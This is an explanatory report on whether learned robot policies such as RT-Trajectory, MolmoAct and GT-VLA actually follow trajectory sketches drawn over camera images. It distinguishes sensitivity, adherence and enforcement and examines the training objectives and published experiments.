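# Do robots follow a drawn path or only take it as a hint?

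## What is a trajectory sketch, and what would it mean for it to bind a robot?

A trajectory sketch is a line drawn over a picture from a robot's camera as an instruction to the robot. It shows where the gripper should start, which way it should travel, and where it should finish. Google DeepMind and academic partners introduced one such system, RT-Trajectory, in 2023, and several later robot models also accept a path in the image. Anyone who draws the line will probably expect the arm to follow it. Whether the arm does so, and whether anything constrains it to, depends on how the robot turns images into motion.

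A *policy* is a learned program that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a small movement of the arm, repeating this until the task ends. The gripper or tool at the end of the arm is called the *end-effector*. The policy learns how to move from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of every image and movement as a person steers the robot through a task. RT-Trajectory learned from about 73,000 demonstrations of kitchen jobs such as picking up a can or closing a drawer.

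The usual way to learn from such recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat it as ordinary regression. For recorded pairs of an observation *o* and an action *a*, training adjusts the policy π to make the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*) as small as possible, so that the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. When the trained policy runs, small errors add up, the arm drifts into positions that the demonstrations rarely or never contained, and the policy's output gets worse. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. New camera images let the policy respond when the arm drifts, but as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, feedback does not ensure that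 the demonstrations cover every situation the arm gets into.

### An apple, a plate and a glass

Suppose a table has an apple on the left, a plate on the right, and a glass halfway between them. A person wants a robot arm to put the apple on the plate and to go around the glass on the way.

*Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) describes a drawing program built for RT-Trajectory. The person sees the first camera image and drags the mouse across it, from the gripper to the apple, then in a wide curve past the glass to the plate. Clicking on the apple adds a green circle to mark where the gripper should close, and clicking on the plate adds a blue circle to mark where it should open. The person can also enter heights for chosen points, and the program fills in the heights between them.

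The result is a separate image with the curve and circles on a blank background. The amount of red along the curve shows progress in time, and in one version the amount of green shows height. Throughout the run, the policy receives this image together with the camera images. If somebody moves the glass halfway through, only the camera images change.

A person doesn't have to draw the sketch. Gu and colleagues also made sketches from videos of a human hand, from code written by a language model, and with an image generator. For training, they made sketches from the paths the robot had already taken in its demonstrations. Some newer models predict their own path before acting, which this report calls a *trace*. One is GT-VLA, which Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath (2026) describe as a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained model of images and text. It generates a trace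 towards a target point chosen by a separate model, and updates the trace as the arm moves.

### "What to do" and "how to do it"

Gu and colleagues compare sketches with other kinds of instruction by how much each specifies, which can be too little or too much, and by whether it specifies only the end state ("what to do") or the whole motion ("how to do it").

The instruction "Put the apple on the plate" describes only the end result, and many final arrangements would satisfy it. A goal image, which is a photograph of the finished scene, also describes only the end result, but in too much detail. It fixes the apple's exact position and the background, most of which doesn't matter. It shows the glass standing upright but doesn't specify the route past it. A full video of the task specifies everything at every moment, which is hard for policies to learn from. A trajectory sketch also covers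 the whole motion, but only roughly.

The axes describe typical uses, but language can also describe a route, as in "Go around the glass on the side nearer to you." Gu and colleagues object that some motions are hard to put into words, which is fair for a complicated path but less so for this one.

A sketch is deliberately rough, so that it guides the motion but leaves the policy room to interpret it in light of what the camera shows. The path could instead go to an *inverse-kinematics planner*, a non-learned controller that computes the joint angles for each given position and moves the arm there. But the planner needs positions in three dimensions, and a flat drawing shows only movement within the frame, such as left or right. As *L2D2* (2025) notes, it doesn't show how far into the frame the arm should go. The planner also repeats the drawer's mistakes, so if the line misses the apple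 by a few centimetres, the gripper misses it too. A learned policy can take the general direction from the line and find the apple with the camera.

But a policy with room to correct a bad line also has room to leave a good one.

### Sensitivity, adherence and enforcement

"The robot follows the drawing" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence of another.

*Sensitivity* is how much the motion changes when only the sketch changes. If the arm takes path τ(*s*) when the policy is given sketch *s*, and path τ(*s′*) when it is given sketch *s′* in the same scene, sensitivity concerns the distance between the two paths. *Adherence* is how close the executed path stays to the sketch, so it concerns the distance between τ(*s*) and *s*. Several distance measures would work. *Enforcement* is a mechanism that prevents or rejects motions that leave the sketch by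 more than a set amount. Executed paths alone, however many are collected, cannot establish that such a mechanism exists.

In the example of the table with the glass, a policy can be sensitive to a drawing without following it closely. Suppose one drawing bows 20 centimetres to the near side of the straight line between apple and plate, and another bows 20 centimetres to the far side, but the arm bows only 5 centimetres to whichever side the person drew. Swapping the drawings moves the path by 10 centimetres, yet at its widest point the path is 15 centimetres from the drawing it was given. If the glass and the apple each have a radius of 4 centimetres, their centres must stay at least 8 centimetres apart at the same height to avoid a collision, so the apple hits the glass on either side.

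Gu and colleagues report a real case of sensitivity to the sketch, also with an apple, which the robot had to put on one level of a tiered stand. With the same starting scene, a poor sketch led to failure and a better one to success. To reach a high level, they advise drawing a path that rises above the target and then comes down to it. The sketch clearly affected the outcome, but that is a separate question from how closely the arm followed the drawn line. Their advice also suggests that people may have to learn which drawing produces the motion they want.

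A robot can also show adherence without sensitivity. If nearly all demonstrations passed obstacles on the near side, a trained policy could ignore the sketch and still closely follow a path drawn on that side. Drawing a far-side path would reveal the coincidence, because the arm would still pass on the near side. This is a concern with VLAs, which, according to Zhong and colleagues, often repeat memorised behaviour when the instruction calls for something else. Closeness to the sketch is therefore the strongest evidence of sensitivity when the sketch shows a path the robot would not have taken anyway.

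Suppose a policy has both properties, and the arm stays within 3 centimetres of the drawing in all 100 test runs. Its adherence is excellent, but nothing enforces it. A robot that strays in 3 per cent of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same record. The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones, and a new tablecloth or a taller glass may be enough to break that assumption.

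Even when a sketch is enforced, the robot may not complete the task safely. A monitor that stops the arm whenever it strays more than 5 centimetres from the sketch enforces it, but the stopped arm doesn't deliver the apple. With a limit of 30 centimetres, the arm could hit the glass without triggering a stop.

*LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) observes that studies of visual guidance for robots, including drawn trajectories, judge performance mainly by whether the robot completed the task. This measure doesn't show whether the robot followed the drawn path. A robot that smashes a glass while moving an apple to a plate would still count as successful. *Referring-Aware Visuomotor Policy Learning for Closed-Loop Manipulation* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a run as successful only if the robot finishes the task and its end-effector passes through a designated point on the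 way.

Papers use different terms, which makes them harder to compare. *Bridging Perception and Action* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for how closely a policy follows the guidance it receives. The paper describes its Sensitivity Score as a measure of how changes in the guidance affect the motion, but the formula averages the mismatch between guidance and motion. The score therefore measures what this report calls adherence, with lower values meaning closer following.

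### Constraint, preference or evidence

So far we have treated the drawing as a line that the arm is near or far from, without saying what status the line should have.

A trajectory sketch could be a *hard constraint*, which rules out any motion outside it. It could be a *soft preference*, where the robot favors staying on the line but other considerations can outweigh that. Or it could be *evidence of intent*, which the policy uses to infer which task the person has in mind.

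Control theory has exact forms for the first two. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety, which carry over to a sketch if *e* is the end-effector's distance from the drawn path at a given moment and δ is the distance the person will tolerate:

- Under a hard constraint, *e* ≤ δ at every moment, guaranteed.
- Under a probabilistic constraint, *e* ≤ δ holds with at least some stated probability, such as 99 per cent.
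- Under a soft constraint, *e* ≤ δ + ε, where ε is an allowance for straying, and the robot pays a penalty that grows with it.

A hard constraint needs something to enforce it. Brunke and colleagues describe one method for doing this, tube-based model predictive control. The controller plans a path with some margin, and a second, stabilising controller keeps the robot inside a "tube" around that path. This is guaranteed only if disturbances stay within a bound known in advance.

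*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that they need accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. Soft constraints suit preferences, and violations from which the robot can recover. On that advice, one drawing may need a soft constraint over the empty part of the table, where a wobble does no harm, and a hard one beside the glass, where a wobble could break it.

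Some departures from the sketch are improvements. In one of Gu and colleagues' runs, the sketch led to a drawer handle, but the robot failed to open the drawer by the handle and then pulled it open by its edge. A strict limit around the line might have blocked the second attempt. Zhong and colleagues remove the trace from some of GT-VLA's training images because blindly following a flat path can do harm where depth or contact matters. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) deliberately keep the user's influence soft, letting users nudge a robot's motion with inputs that "guide rather than override" the policy.

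The idea of a drawing as evidence has a formal version too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat whatever a person does to instruct or correct a robot as a choice among options, made more or less sensibly in view of what the person wants. They apply this to demonstrations, corrections, language and even switching the robot off, and a drawing fits the same scheme. If *r* is a possible set of wishes, which assigns a value to every path, and *c*\* is the path the person drew, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

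P(*r* | *c*\*) ∝ P(*r*) · exp(β *r*(*c*\*)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c*)),

where the sum runs over all the paths *c* that the person could have drawn, and β says how reliably people pick what they value.

Suppose there are two possible paths, straight and bowed, and the person wants either to spare the glass or to be quick. The path that suits the person's wish has value 1 and the other has value 0. If both wishes are equally likely at first and β = 2, a bowed drawing raises the probability that the person wants to spare the glass from 50 to 88 per cent. With β = 5, it rises above 99 per cent. In the limit of a perfectly reliable person, the drawing becomes a constraint on what the robot may believe about the person's wishes, but the arm can still take any path that serves them.

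The difference shows when someone moves the glass onto the line after it is drawn. Under a hard constraint with a narrow limit, the arm must either hit the glass or stop. Under a soft preference, the outcome depends on whether leaving the line or hitting the glass carries the larger penalty. A robot that treats the drawing as evidence of what the person wants would go around the glass, because the person probably drew the bow to avoid it. Most people would want that here, but if they had drawn the bow to avoid something the camera cannot see, such as a wet patch on the table, they would want the arm to keep to the line.

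RT-Trajectory does not explicitly choose among these. Its policy has no set limit around the line, has no stated penalty for leaving it, and does not compute probabilities over the person's wishes. Gu and colleagues write that it "makes its best effort" in following the sketch. They add that a user may want stricter enforcement in certain regions, such as near fragile objects the arm should avoid, but leave that to future work.

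## How does training teach a policy what a sketch means?

RT-Trajectory's policy cannot use a sketch before training, and it learns to use one only from the demonstrations. The "best effort" that Gu and colleagues describe therefore depends on how they turned demonstrations into sketches and on what they trained the policy to get right.

### From a recorded motion to a picture

During a demonstration, the robot's sensors record the gripper's 3D position at every step. Gu and colleagues project each position into the camera image. This requires a calibrated camera, meaning they know where it sits relative to the robot and how its lens maps the scene onto pixels. They also assume that the camera and the robot's base stay still. They join consecutive pixel positions with straight lines on a blank image. The result is a *hindsight sketch*, a drawing made after the fact from the path the robot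 took.

The red value that marks progress along the curve is (*t* + 1)/*T* at step *t* of a demonstration with *T* steps, so it rises from near zero at the start to full red at the end. Where a path crosses itself, the shade shows which part comes first. Because the scale is relative to the demonstration's length, a slow and a fast demonstration along the same path can produce the same picture.

The gripper's joint positions determine which steps get the circles for grasping and releasing. If the fingers have closed less than the controller commanded, something is probably between them. A green circle marks the step where this begins, and a blue circle marks the step where it ends.

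A large part of this method's appeal is that it automatically turns existing demonstrations into training data for sketches, without anyone drawing a line. The demonstrators, therefore, were not trying to follow a sketch.

The policy is a modified RT-1, an earlier Google robot policy that takes in the last six camera frames. Each frame has three colour channels. Gu and colleagues stack the sketch's three channels on top, so every frame becomes a six-channel image with the same sketch in it. The policy first processes these images with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. That network had no weights for the extra channels, so they add those weights and set them all to zero.

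The weights start at zero, so the sketch doesn't affect the policy's output when training begins. They can move away from zero only if that improves the policy's predictions. Gu and colleagues also remove the parts of RT-1 that take in language, so the sketch is the only instruction.

### What the training rewards

The training is behaviour cloning, with the sketch as an extra input. Write *x*ₜ for the camera frame at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the demonstrator's action and *c* for the hindsight sketch. Training minimises

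L(π) = −Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₅, …, *x*ₜ, *c*),

where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. (The paper's text speaks of minimising the log-likelihood, which drops the minus sign.)

The sketch appears only to the right of the bar, as something the policy may use to predict the action. No part of the formula measures how far the gripper is from the line. A loss that did would need a second term, for instance

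λ Σ *d*(*q*ₜ₊₁, *c*),

where *q*ₜ₊₁ is the point in the image to which the policy's predicted action would take the gripper, *d* is the distance from that point to the line, and λ sets how much departures count. Some later methods do penalise departure. Measuring the distance along the recorded path instead would achieve nothing, because the sketch is a drawing of that path and the distance is always zero.

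A policy can still learn to follow the line as a by-product of this kind of training. In every demonstration, if the line bends left from the gripper's current position, the demonstrator went left next. The line is therefore a strong hint about the next action, which is the best reason to expect the policy to follow it to some extent. But the policy benefits from following the line only as far as doing so helps it predict the demonstrator's next action.

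The loss also doesn't depend on what a wrong action would do. Suppose the demonstrator passes the glass on the near side, and the policy gives that action a probability of 90 per cent. The loss is the same whether the other 10 per cent belongs to an action that strays a centimetre from the line or to one that drives the apple into the glass.

### The line was always right

Every hindsight sketch matches its demonstration, so the policy is never trained on a bad drawing. A line made from a real motion ends where the gripper went and includes only turns the arm could make. A person drawing with a mouse may end the line three centimetres from the apple or run it straight through the glass.

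The hope is that a learned policy will go for the apple when the line leads elsewhere. In the demonstrations, however, the line always led to the object, so a policy that relies on the line and one that relies on the camera would both have predicted the actions well. Testing is needed to find out which of the two training produces.

Gu and colleagues tried sketches unlike the ones in training. Those taken from videos of human hands were more wobbly, and those generated by code that a language model wrote were unnaturally straight. The robot still completed the task in most runs, so the policy tolerates some mismatch.

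Their hand-drawn sketches are weaker evidence on this point because the researchers had selected them by trial and error. For each test scene, they tried different drawings on a separate copy of the policy, within a fixed budget of attempts, and kept the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. They then used these drawings to test policies trained from other random seeds. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it doesn't show how a policy would respond to a newcomer's first drawing.

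Hindsight sketches match the gripper's motion exactly, so the training data also contain no examples of the gripper returning to the line after drifting off it. This second omission may matter more for adherence than the first. If the arm slips five centimetres to one side in use, it could return to the line, carry on parallel to it, or head straight for the end, and the demonstrations don't favour any of these. A conventional path-following controller, by contrast, measures its distance from the path and corrects it.

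An obvious remedy is to add small random errors to the training sketches. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes a system for instructing household robots by sketching on a photograph, shifts each point of a sketch at random, with a standard deviation of one pixel, and rotates segments by up to 5 degrees and scales them by up to 10 per cent. A 200-pixel line that turns 5 degrees about its midpoint moves by less than 9 pixels at either end. Changes this small can account for a shaky hand, but hardly for a line that passes through an obstacle such as a glass.

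Zhong and colleagues bend GT-VLA's training traces with smooth noise, so the traces still look like plausible paths but no longer match the demonstration. The bending seems to help a good deal. On simulated tasks absent from training, GT-VLA succeeded in 43.8 per cent of runs, compared with 33.1 per cent for a version trained without it.

This remedy has a drawback, though, for anyone who wants the arm to keep to the line. A policy trained on slightly inaccurate lines learns not to treat them as exact. Its best prediction is then the path the demonstrator probably took, which it can estimate partly from the line and partly from the scene. Noise therefore makes the sketch less of a constraint and more evidence of intent. That may well help someone who draws carelessly, but it could make the results worse for someone who draws carefully.

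### When the scene gives the route away

Even a perfect sketch helps a policy only if it adds information to what the camera shows. Information theory can measure how much it adds.

Suppose that 95 per cent of demonstrations in scenes like the one with the glass pass it on the near side. A policy that ignores the sketch does best by giving the near side a probability of 0.95. With logarithms to base 2, so that the loss comes out in bits, the choice of side then costs 0.074 bits in each near-side demonstration and 4.32 bits in each far-side one. The average is

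0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits.

A policy that reads the side off the sketch has zero loss on this choice, so reading the sketch can reduce the loss by at most 0.29 bits. That reduction would be a full bit if the demonstrations split evenly between the two sides, and zero if they all went the same way, in which case a policy that ignores the sketch when choosing a side would do as well as one that reads it.

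This 0.29-bit reduction in prediction error also comes only once per demonstration. When the arm is already halfway round the near side, the camera shows which side it is taking, so the sketch adds no information about the side. A demonstration might have a hundred steps, each with its own prediction error, so the reduction can easily be a tiny part of the total.

Researchers have worked out the same argument for instructions in words. If *a* is the action, *v* the camera view and ℓ the instruction, then

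0 ≤ H(*a* | *v*) − H(*a* | *v*, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The middle part is how much the instruction helps in predicting the action. It can't exceed H(ℓ | *v*), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once one has seen the scene. If a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet", the words are almost worthless for training.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an imbalance in the data makes this worse, because a demonstration contains many different images and actions but only one instruction. *APT* (2026) goes further, arguing that training is biased towards ignoring the instruction, since a policy that uses only vision is simpler and has barely higher loss than one that also uses the instruction. The inequality between the losses is a theorem, while the claim about bias is a plausible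 argument built on it. That argument has limits, because the vision-only policy still has higher loss, so the best possible policy would use the instruction.

Experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends heavily on the data. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of runs, compared with 47.8 per cent for a version that had the instructions. With 50 runs per task, chance alone could produce a gap that large.

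In the same comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the policy without instructions scored between 86.0 and 99.6 per cent on the three parts where each scene goes with a single task. On the fourth part, LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8 per cent, while the policy with instructions scored 97.4. So this kind of model learns to use instructions when the scene alone doesn't show which task to do.

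Lian and colleagues also compared training losses on real recordings, including the RT-1 collection that RT-Trajectory uses. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, which seems generous because the first is about 60% higher than the second.

These experiments used language instructions, and the argument doesn't carry over to sketches unchanged. Thousands of demonstrations can share the instruction "put the apple on the plate", but a hindsight sketch records every wobble of the one motion it came from. Even when the scene determines which side of the glass to pass, the line still helps to predict the exact next movement, so training should push a policy to follow the line closely in small details.

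If every demonstration goes round the near side of an object, the policy learns to tell one near-side path from another, but it gets no practice at following a sketch round the far side. RT-Trajectory's training data may have had little variety of this kind, since the paper describes the training paths on the tabletop as direct. The paper also shows the robot performing more roundabout motions, so the policy can go beyond its examples at least some of the time.

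A sketch also offers a policy a shortcut that a sentence doesn't. The two circles and the end of the line are often enough to show what to grasp and where to release it. A policy could use only those marks and take its usual route between the two points. Its success rate might be excellent even though it ignored the drawn path.

### Showing more than one way to continue

If a lack of alternatives in the data is the trouble, adding alternatives should help. The best evidence for this again comes from language.

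In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure what they call steerability by starting a robot on one task, changing the instruction partway through, and counting how often it completes the new task from there. This tests task switching, so a high score is not evidence that an arm follows a path closely.

Chen and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO-Goal, all of which complete more than 90 per cent of its tasks when the instruction stays the same. When the instruction was switched during a run, the scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40, where 1 would mean that every switch succeeded. Switching mostly worked early in a run and failed later, which fits the idea that an instruction matters at the fork and little afterwards. To find out why, they also examined one policy's internal representation of the camera images. A simple classifier could tell from this representation which of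 two instructions the policy was carrying out, but only once the robot had moved an object. After that, the policy can continue the task using the scene, and the training data did not require it to check whether the instruction had changed.

Chen and colleagues link low steerability to the distribution of training paths. Most of LIBERO's paths cluster in a small part of the space, and tasks whose paths overlap more tend to be easier to switch between. Where paths don't overlap, the training data has no examples of the same situation continuing differently under different instructions.

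The clustering alone is only a pattern in plotted paths, and Chen and colleagues say only that it "potentially" reduces steerability. They got stronger evidence by generating motions that leave one task midway and join another, and adding these to the training data. Steerability rose by 8.8 per cent in simulation, and the number of successful switches on a real arm more than doubled.

For a drawn route, the equivalent would be demonstrations that start in the same scene and bring the apple to the same plate by different paths. Hindsight sketches would make such data easy to label, but somebody still has to steer the robot along the less direct paths.

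In one study, how strongly an instruction influenced a policy's actions correlated with steerability (*r* = 0.74). But a strong influence didn't guarantee correct behaviour, because different instructions could push the robot towards different wrong actions. Training data that strengthens a sketch's influence could therefore make a robot respond to changes in the drawing without making it follow the path.

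Zhong and colleagues black out the camera image in some of GT-VLA's training examples, leaving only the trace visible. The policy can't infer the route from the scene in those examples, so the trace provides nearly all the available information. Without this masking, average success fell from 43.8 to 30.6 per cent, the largest drop among the three changes to the training data that they tested. Success fell from 50.8 to 29.0 per cent in the LIBERO tasks about spatial arrangements, but hardly changed in LIBERO-Goal.

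### One drawing, or a new trace at every step

RT-Trajectory's policy takes as input a single picture of the whole path, from the first step to the last. MolmoAct, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, learns from a different kind of path. It first generates a rough code for the depth of the scene, then a trace, and then the action (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*).

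Each frame of a demonstration gets its own trace, which consists of one to five points joined by straight lines. The trace starts at the gripper's position in that frame and ends at its position at the end of the demonstration, with up to three points spaced evenly in time between them.

Lee and colleagues find these points by showing each frame to Molmo, the vision-language model that MolmoAct builds on, and asking it to point to the gripper. This doesn't require a calibrated camera, so it works on recordings for which nobody noted the camera's position, but the points include any errors Molmo makes.

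A second kind of training example is meant to let users draw a trace themselves. The recorded trace is drawn onto the camera image, and the model learns to predict the next action from this image and the instruction in words. The first stage of training includes 10.5 million of these examples, as many as of the ordinary kind, and a later stage with household tasks adds another million.

The objective again contains no distance from the line. MolmoAct divides each component of an action into 256 bins, and the loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct bin. And because the words already name the object and the destination, the trace has less left to add than a sketch does in RT-Trajectory. (Steering MolmoAct with a drawn trace does work to some extent, but how well is a separate matter.)

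Five points can describe a simple bow, but they may miss a short detour. In a demonstration of 100 steps, a little under the average in the data that Lee and colleagues collected, the arm might swing around a glass between steps 53 and 73. The trace in the first frame has points at about steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The whole detour falls between two of them, so the trace runs straight past it, possibly through the glass. By step 40, the points have moved to steps 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Two of them now lie on the detour, so it appears in the trace as the arm gets closer. This does little harm in training, since the model only has to predict the next action, but the first trace is misleading for a person who uses it to check where the arm will go.

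A trace that always starts at the gripper also avoids a problem with hindsight sketches, which never train the policy on a gap between gripper and line. Each new trace begins at the arm's current position, however far it has strayed, so no gap appears. But the new trace does not preserve the old route. If the arm drifts to the wrong side of the glass, the next trace may continue on that side, with no sign of the original plan. RT-Trajectory's fixed drawing keeps the original route in view, but its policy was not trained to return to it.

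A user's drawing can have both weaknesses. If the user draws one line for MolmoAct and leaves it on the image, the start of the line falls further behind the gripper as the arm advances, and no training trace looked like that. A program could erase the part the arm has already covered, but identifying that part gets harder once the arm has left the line.

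## How closely did RT-Trajectory follow its sketches?

Training encourages RT-Trajectory's policy to follow the drawn line but doesn't penalize it for leaving the line, so only runs on a real robot can show how closely it follows. Gu and colleagues did many such runs, but they counted how often the robot finished the task and did not report how far the gripper strayed from the drawing. Their experiments therefore provide mostly indirect evidence of how closely the robot followed its sketches.

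### Seven new skills

The robot, made by Everyday Robots, had wheels, a seven-jointed arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera in its head. The training demonstrations covered eight skills, such as picking up an object, moving it next to another one and opening a drawer. *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, final ICLR 2024 version) tested the policy on seven other skills. The robot had to put fruit into unfamiliar containers, stand an object upright and then move it, move objects within a drawer, place snacks in an empty slot of a drawer, pick things up from a chair, fold a towel and turn a swivel chair.

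For each skill, the researchers photographed several starting scenes through the robot's camera and drew a sketch for each one. Before each run, they put the objects back where the photograph showed them. They compared two versions of RT-Trajectory, one with flat sketches and one with sketches that also show height, against three other policies, RT-1, RT-2 and RT-1-Goal. RT-1 and RT-2 take instructions in words, but RT-2's training also included questions and answers about images from the internet. RT-1-Goal takes a photograph of the finished scene instead.

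RT-Trajectory succeeded in 50 per cent of runs with flat sketches and 67 per cent with sketches that also showed height. RT-1 succeeded in 17 per cent, RT-2 in 11 per cent and RT-1-Goal in 26 per cent. Gu and colleagues report 64 trials per policy, but the scenes they list add up to 58, and the two sketch policies' percentages for each skill fit totals of 29 and 39 successes in 58 runs. With 58 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 67 per cent rate is about 54 to 78 per cent, well above the rates for RT-1, RT-2 and RT-1-Goal.

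Google DeepMind's blog post *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) reports a different headline success rate for RT-Trajectory, 63 per cent against 29 per cent for RT-2 on 41 unseen tasks. It doesn't break the figure down, but the gap is in the same direction.

These results are good evidence that the policy uses the sketch to determine what to do. It receives no verbal instructions, and one camera image of a kitchen counter is compatible with many tasks, so the robot could hardly have succeeded this often without using the sketch. But it may have used only the two circles, not the line between them. A test with the circles alone would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

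The arm can succeed without taking the drawn route. If one corner of the towel ends up on the other, the towel is folded, whichever way the gripper went. Gu and colleagues also point out that a grasp only a few centimetres off will fail, so an arm could follow the drawing across the whole table and still not pick up the object.

*HAMSTER* (2025) separates these cases for a later system, in which one model predicts a path and a second carries it out. Its failure analysis distinguishes runs where the path was wrong, runs where the robot didn't follow the path, and runs where the robot followed a correct path but still failed to complete the action. Gu and colleagues give no such breakdown for RT-Trajectory. About a third of its runs failed even when the sketch included height, and any mix of bad sketches, departures from the sketch and poor grasps could explain those failures.

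### What the Fréchet distances compared

Gu and colleagues measure the distance between paths with the discrete Fréchet distance, which pairs up the points of two paths in order so that the largest gap between paired points is as small as possible, then takes that gap as the distance. They used it to compare the gripper's path in each test run, as recorded by the robot's sensors, with the paths in the training demonstrations, and found the ten closest demonstrations for each run.

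Gu and colleagues compared test runs with the closest demonstrations to show that the new skills required new motions. For many of these skills, even the closest demonstrations differed from the test run much more than demonstrations of a familiar skill differ from one another. Some fruit-placing runs closely resembled demonstrations of moving one object next to another. But where the shapes matched, the researchers often found a difference in something that matters for success, such as the height at which the gripper closes.

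This is useful evidence that the policy wasn't replaying its training data, but it doesn't show that the policy was following the sketch. If *D* is the Fréchet distance, τ the executed path, *s* the sketched path and *m* the nearest demonstration, all in the same coordinates, then

*D*(τ, *m*) ≤ *D*(τ, *s*) + *D*(*s*, *m*).

Gu and colleagues measured the left-hand side. When it is large, at least one of the distances on the right must also be fairly large, but it could be either. Suppose the arm ends up 20 centimetres from anything in the training data. It may have followed the sketch there, staying within 2 centimetres of the line, or the policy may have handled an unfamiliar scene badly and moved the arm away from the line. The motion would count as new in both cases.

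Measuring the missing distance, *D*(τ, *s*), would have taken little extra work. The researchers could have used the program that turns demonstrations into hindsight sketches to sketch each test run, then compared the result with the sketch that the policy had received. For some sketches they even had the intended path in three dimensions, from a video with depth information or from computer code.

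Gu and colleagues write, in a caption to pictures of test runs, that the policy can "follow the desired trajectories closely". According to the caption, the pictures show the executed path and the ten closest demonstrations from the camera's viewpoint, the front and the side. The caption doesn't mention the sketch. Readers can see that the arm went somewhere new, but they would also need the sketch to judge how closely the arm followed it.

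The project's website has videos of individual runs with the sketch laid over the picture, so viewers can compare the gripper's path with the line. Gu and colleagues chose these examples, though, and the videos can't show whether the gripper is too close to the camera or too far from it.

Unlike the 2023 preprint, the final version of the paper also has a paragraph on conventional trajectory tracking. It describes controllers that minimise the *tracking error*, the gap between the robot and a reference path, and notes that they can perform worse when the reference is inaccurate. RT-Trajectory is meant to work from a rough sketch. That is a fair reason not to measure success by tracking error, but it hardly justifies leaving the error out of the results, since people who draw a route for the robot will want to know how closely it is likely to follow it.

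### The same path, tracked literally

The experiment that comes closest to testing how closely the policy followed its sketches compares it with an inverse-kinematics planner. Gu and colleagues took some paths from first-person videos of a human hand and others from code that a language model wrote. They gave these paths to the planner, which doesn't use the camera, and turned the same kinds of path into sketches for the policy.

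| Source of the path | Task | Planner | Policy, flat sketch | Policy, sketch with height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human video | Picking up an object | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| Human video | Opening a drawer | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Human video | Folding a towel | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Language model's code | Picking up an object | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Language model's code | Opening a drawer | 71% | 60% | 60% |
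| Language model's code | Folding a towel | 25% | 0% | 25% |

With paths from video, the policy did far better than the planner. It averaged 76 per cent over the three tasks with flat sketches and 88 per cent with sketches that included height. The planner's three rates average 22 per cent, though the paper gives 39. With paths from code, the planner did slightly better, with 60 per cent against the policy's 50 with flat sketches and 58 with height.

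The samples are small, with 18 videos of picking, 10 of drawer opening and 4 of towel folding, so the towel result from video is three successes against one. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for the paths from code, but if it was similar, the planner's lead on drawers amounts to about one run. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues reported only two tasks for each source of paths. They later added drawer opening from video, which strongly favours the policy, and towel folding from code, which doesn't.

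The table compares success rates and doesn't measure how often the policy left the path. The planner tracked its paths and picked up the object 42 per cent of the time, while the policy with height succeeded every time. If both worked from the same paths, the policy must have done something the planner didn't in at least 58 per cent of cases.

But the policy may have outperformed the planner at picking without leaving the drawn line. The planner's path also fixes the gripper's orientation, whereas the sketch shows only where its centre goes. Gu and colleagues attribute the policy's advantage in picking to its ability to adapt to details of the scene, such as which way the object is facing. A robot could do that by turning its wrist while keeping exactly to the line.

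Depth raises the same problem. To get a path from a video, the researchers detected points on the thumb and index finger and used a depth map to place them in three dimensions. A depth error of 4 centimetres would make the planner reach that much too far or too short, but it might barely show in the camera image. A policy with a flat sketch could follow the same line in the image and still close its gripper at the right distance. So the comparison shows that the policy used the camera to correct something, but not how far it moved from the drawing to do so.

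The planner's success depended heavily on the quality of the path. It never opened the drawer with the wobbly paths from video, but succeeded 71 per cent of the time with the straight ones from code that the language model had written for a planner to execute. A robot gains from treating a poor path loosely, but a good path leaves less to correct, so the policy's own mistakes can outweigh any benefit.

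None of these tasks penalized the robot for taking a different route. Suppose the drawn line curves around a glass and ends 3 centimetres short of an apple. One policy might follow the curve and correct only the last few centimetres, which is probably what the person wants. Another might ignore the curve and head straight for the apple. Both would succeed in a test that only checks whether the robot picks up the apple. The comparison therefore shows the benefits of departing from a path but not the harm.

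### What single runs show

Gu and colleagues also describe individual runs, and these point in both directions.

The robot departed most clearly from its sketch when it failed to open a drawer by the handle and then pulled it open by the edge. The sketch, generated by a language model's code, didn't show a grasp at the edge or a second attempt. The project's website has two such runs. Gu and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that don't learn, and it is one for someone who only wants the drawer open. But it also shows that the robot doesn't stop or ask for guidance when the drawn motion fails. If the person had drawn the line to the handle because the edge was freshly painted, the same behaviour would be a fault.

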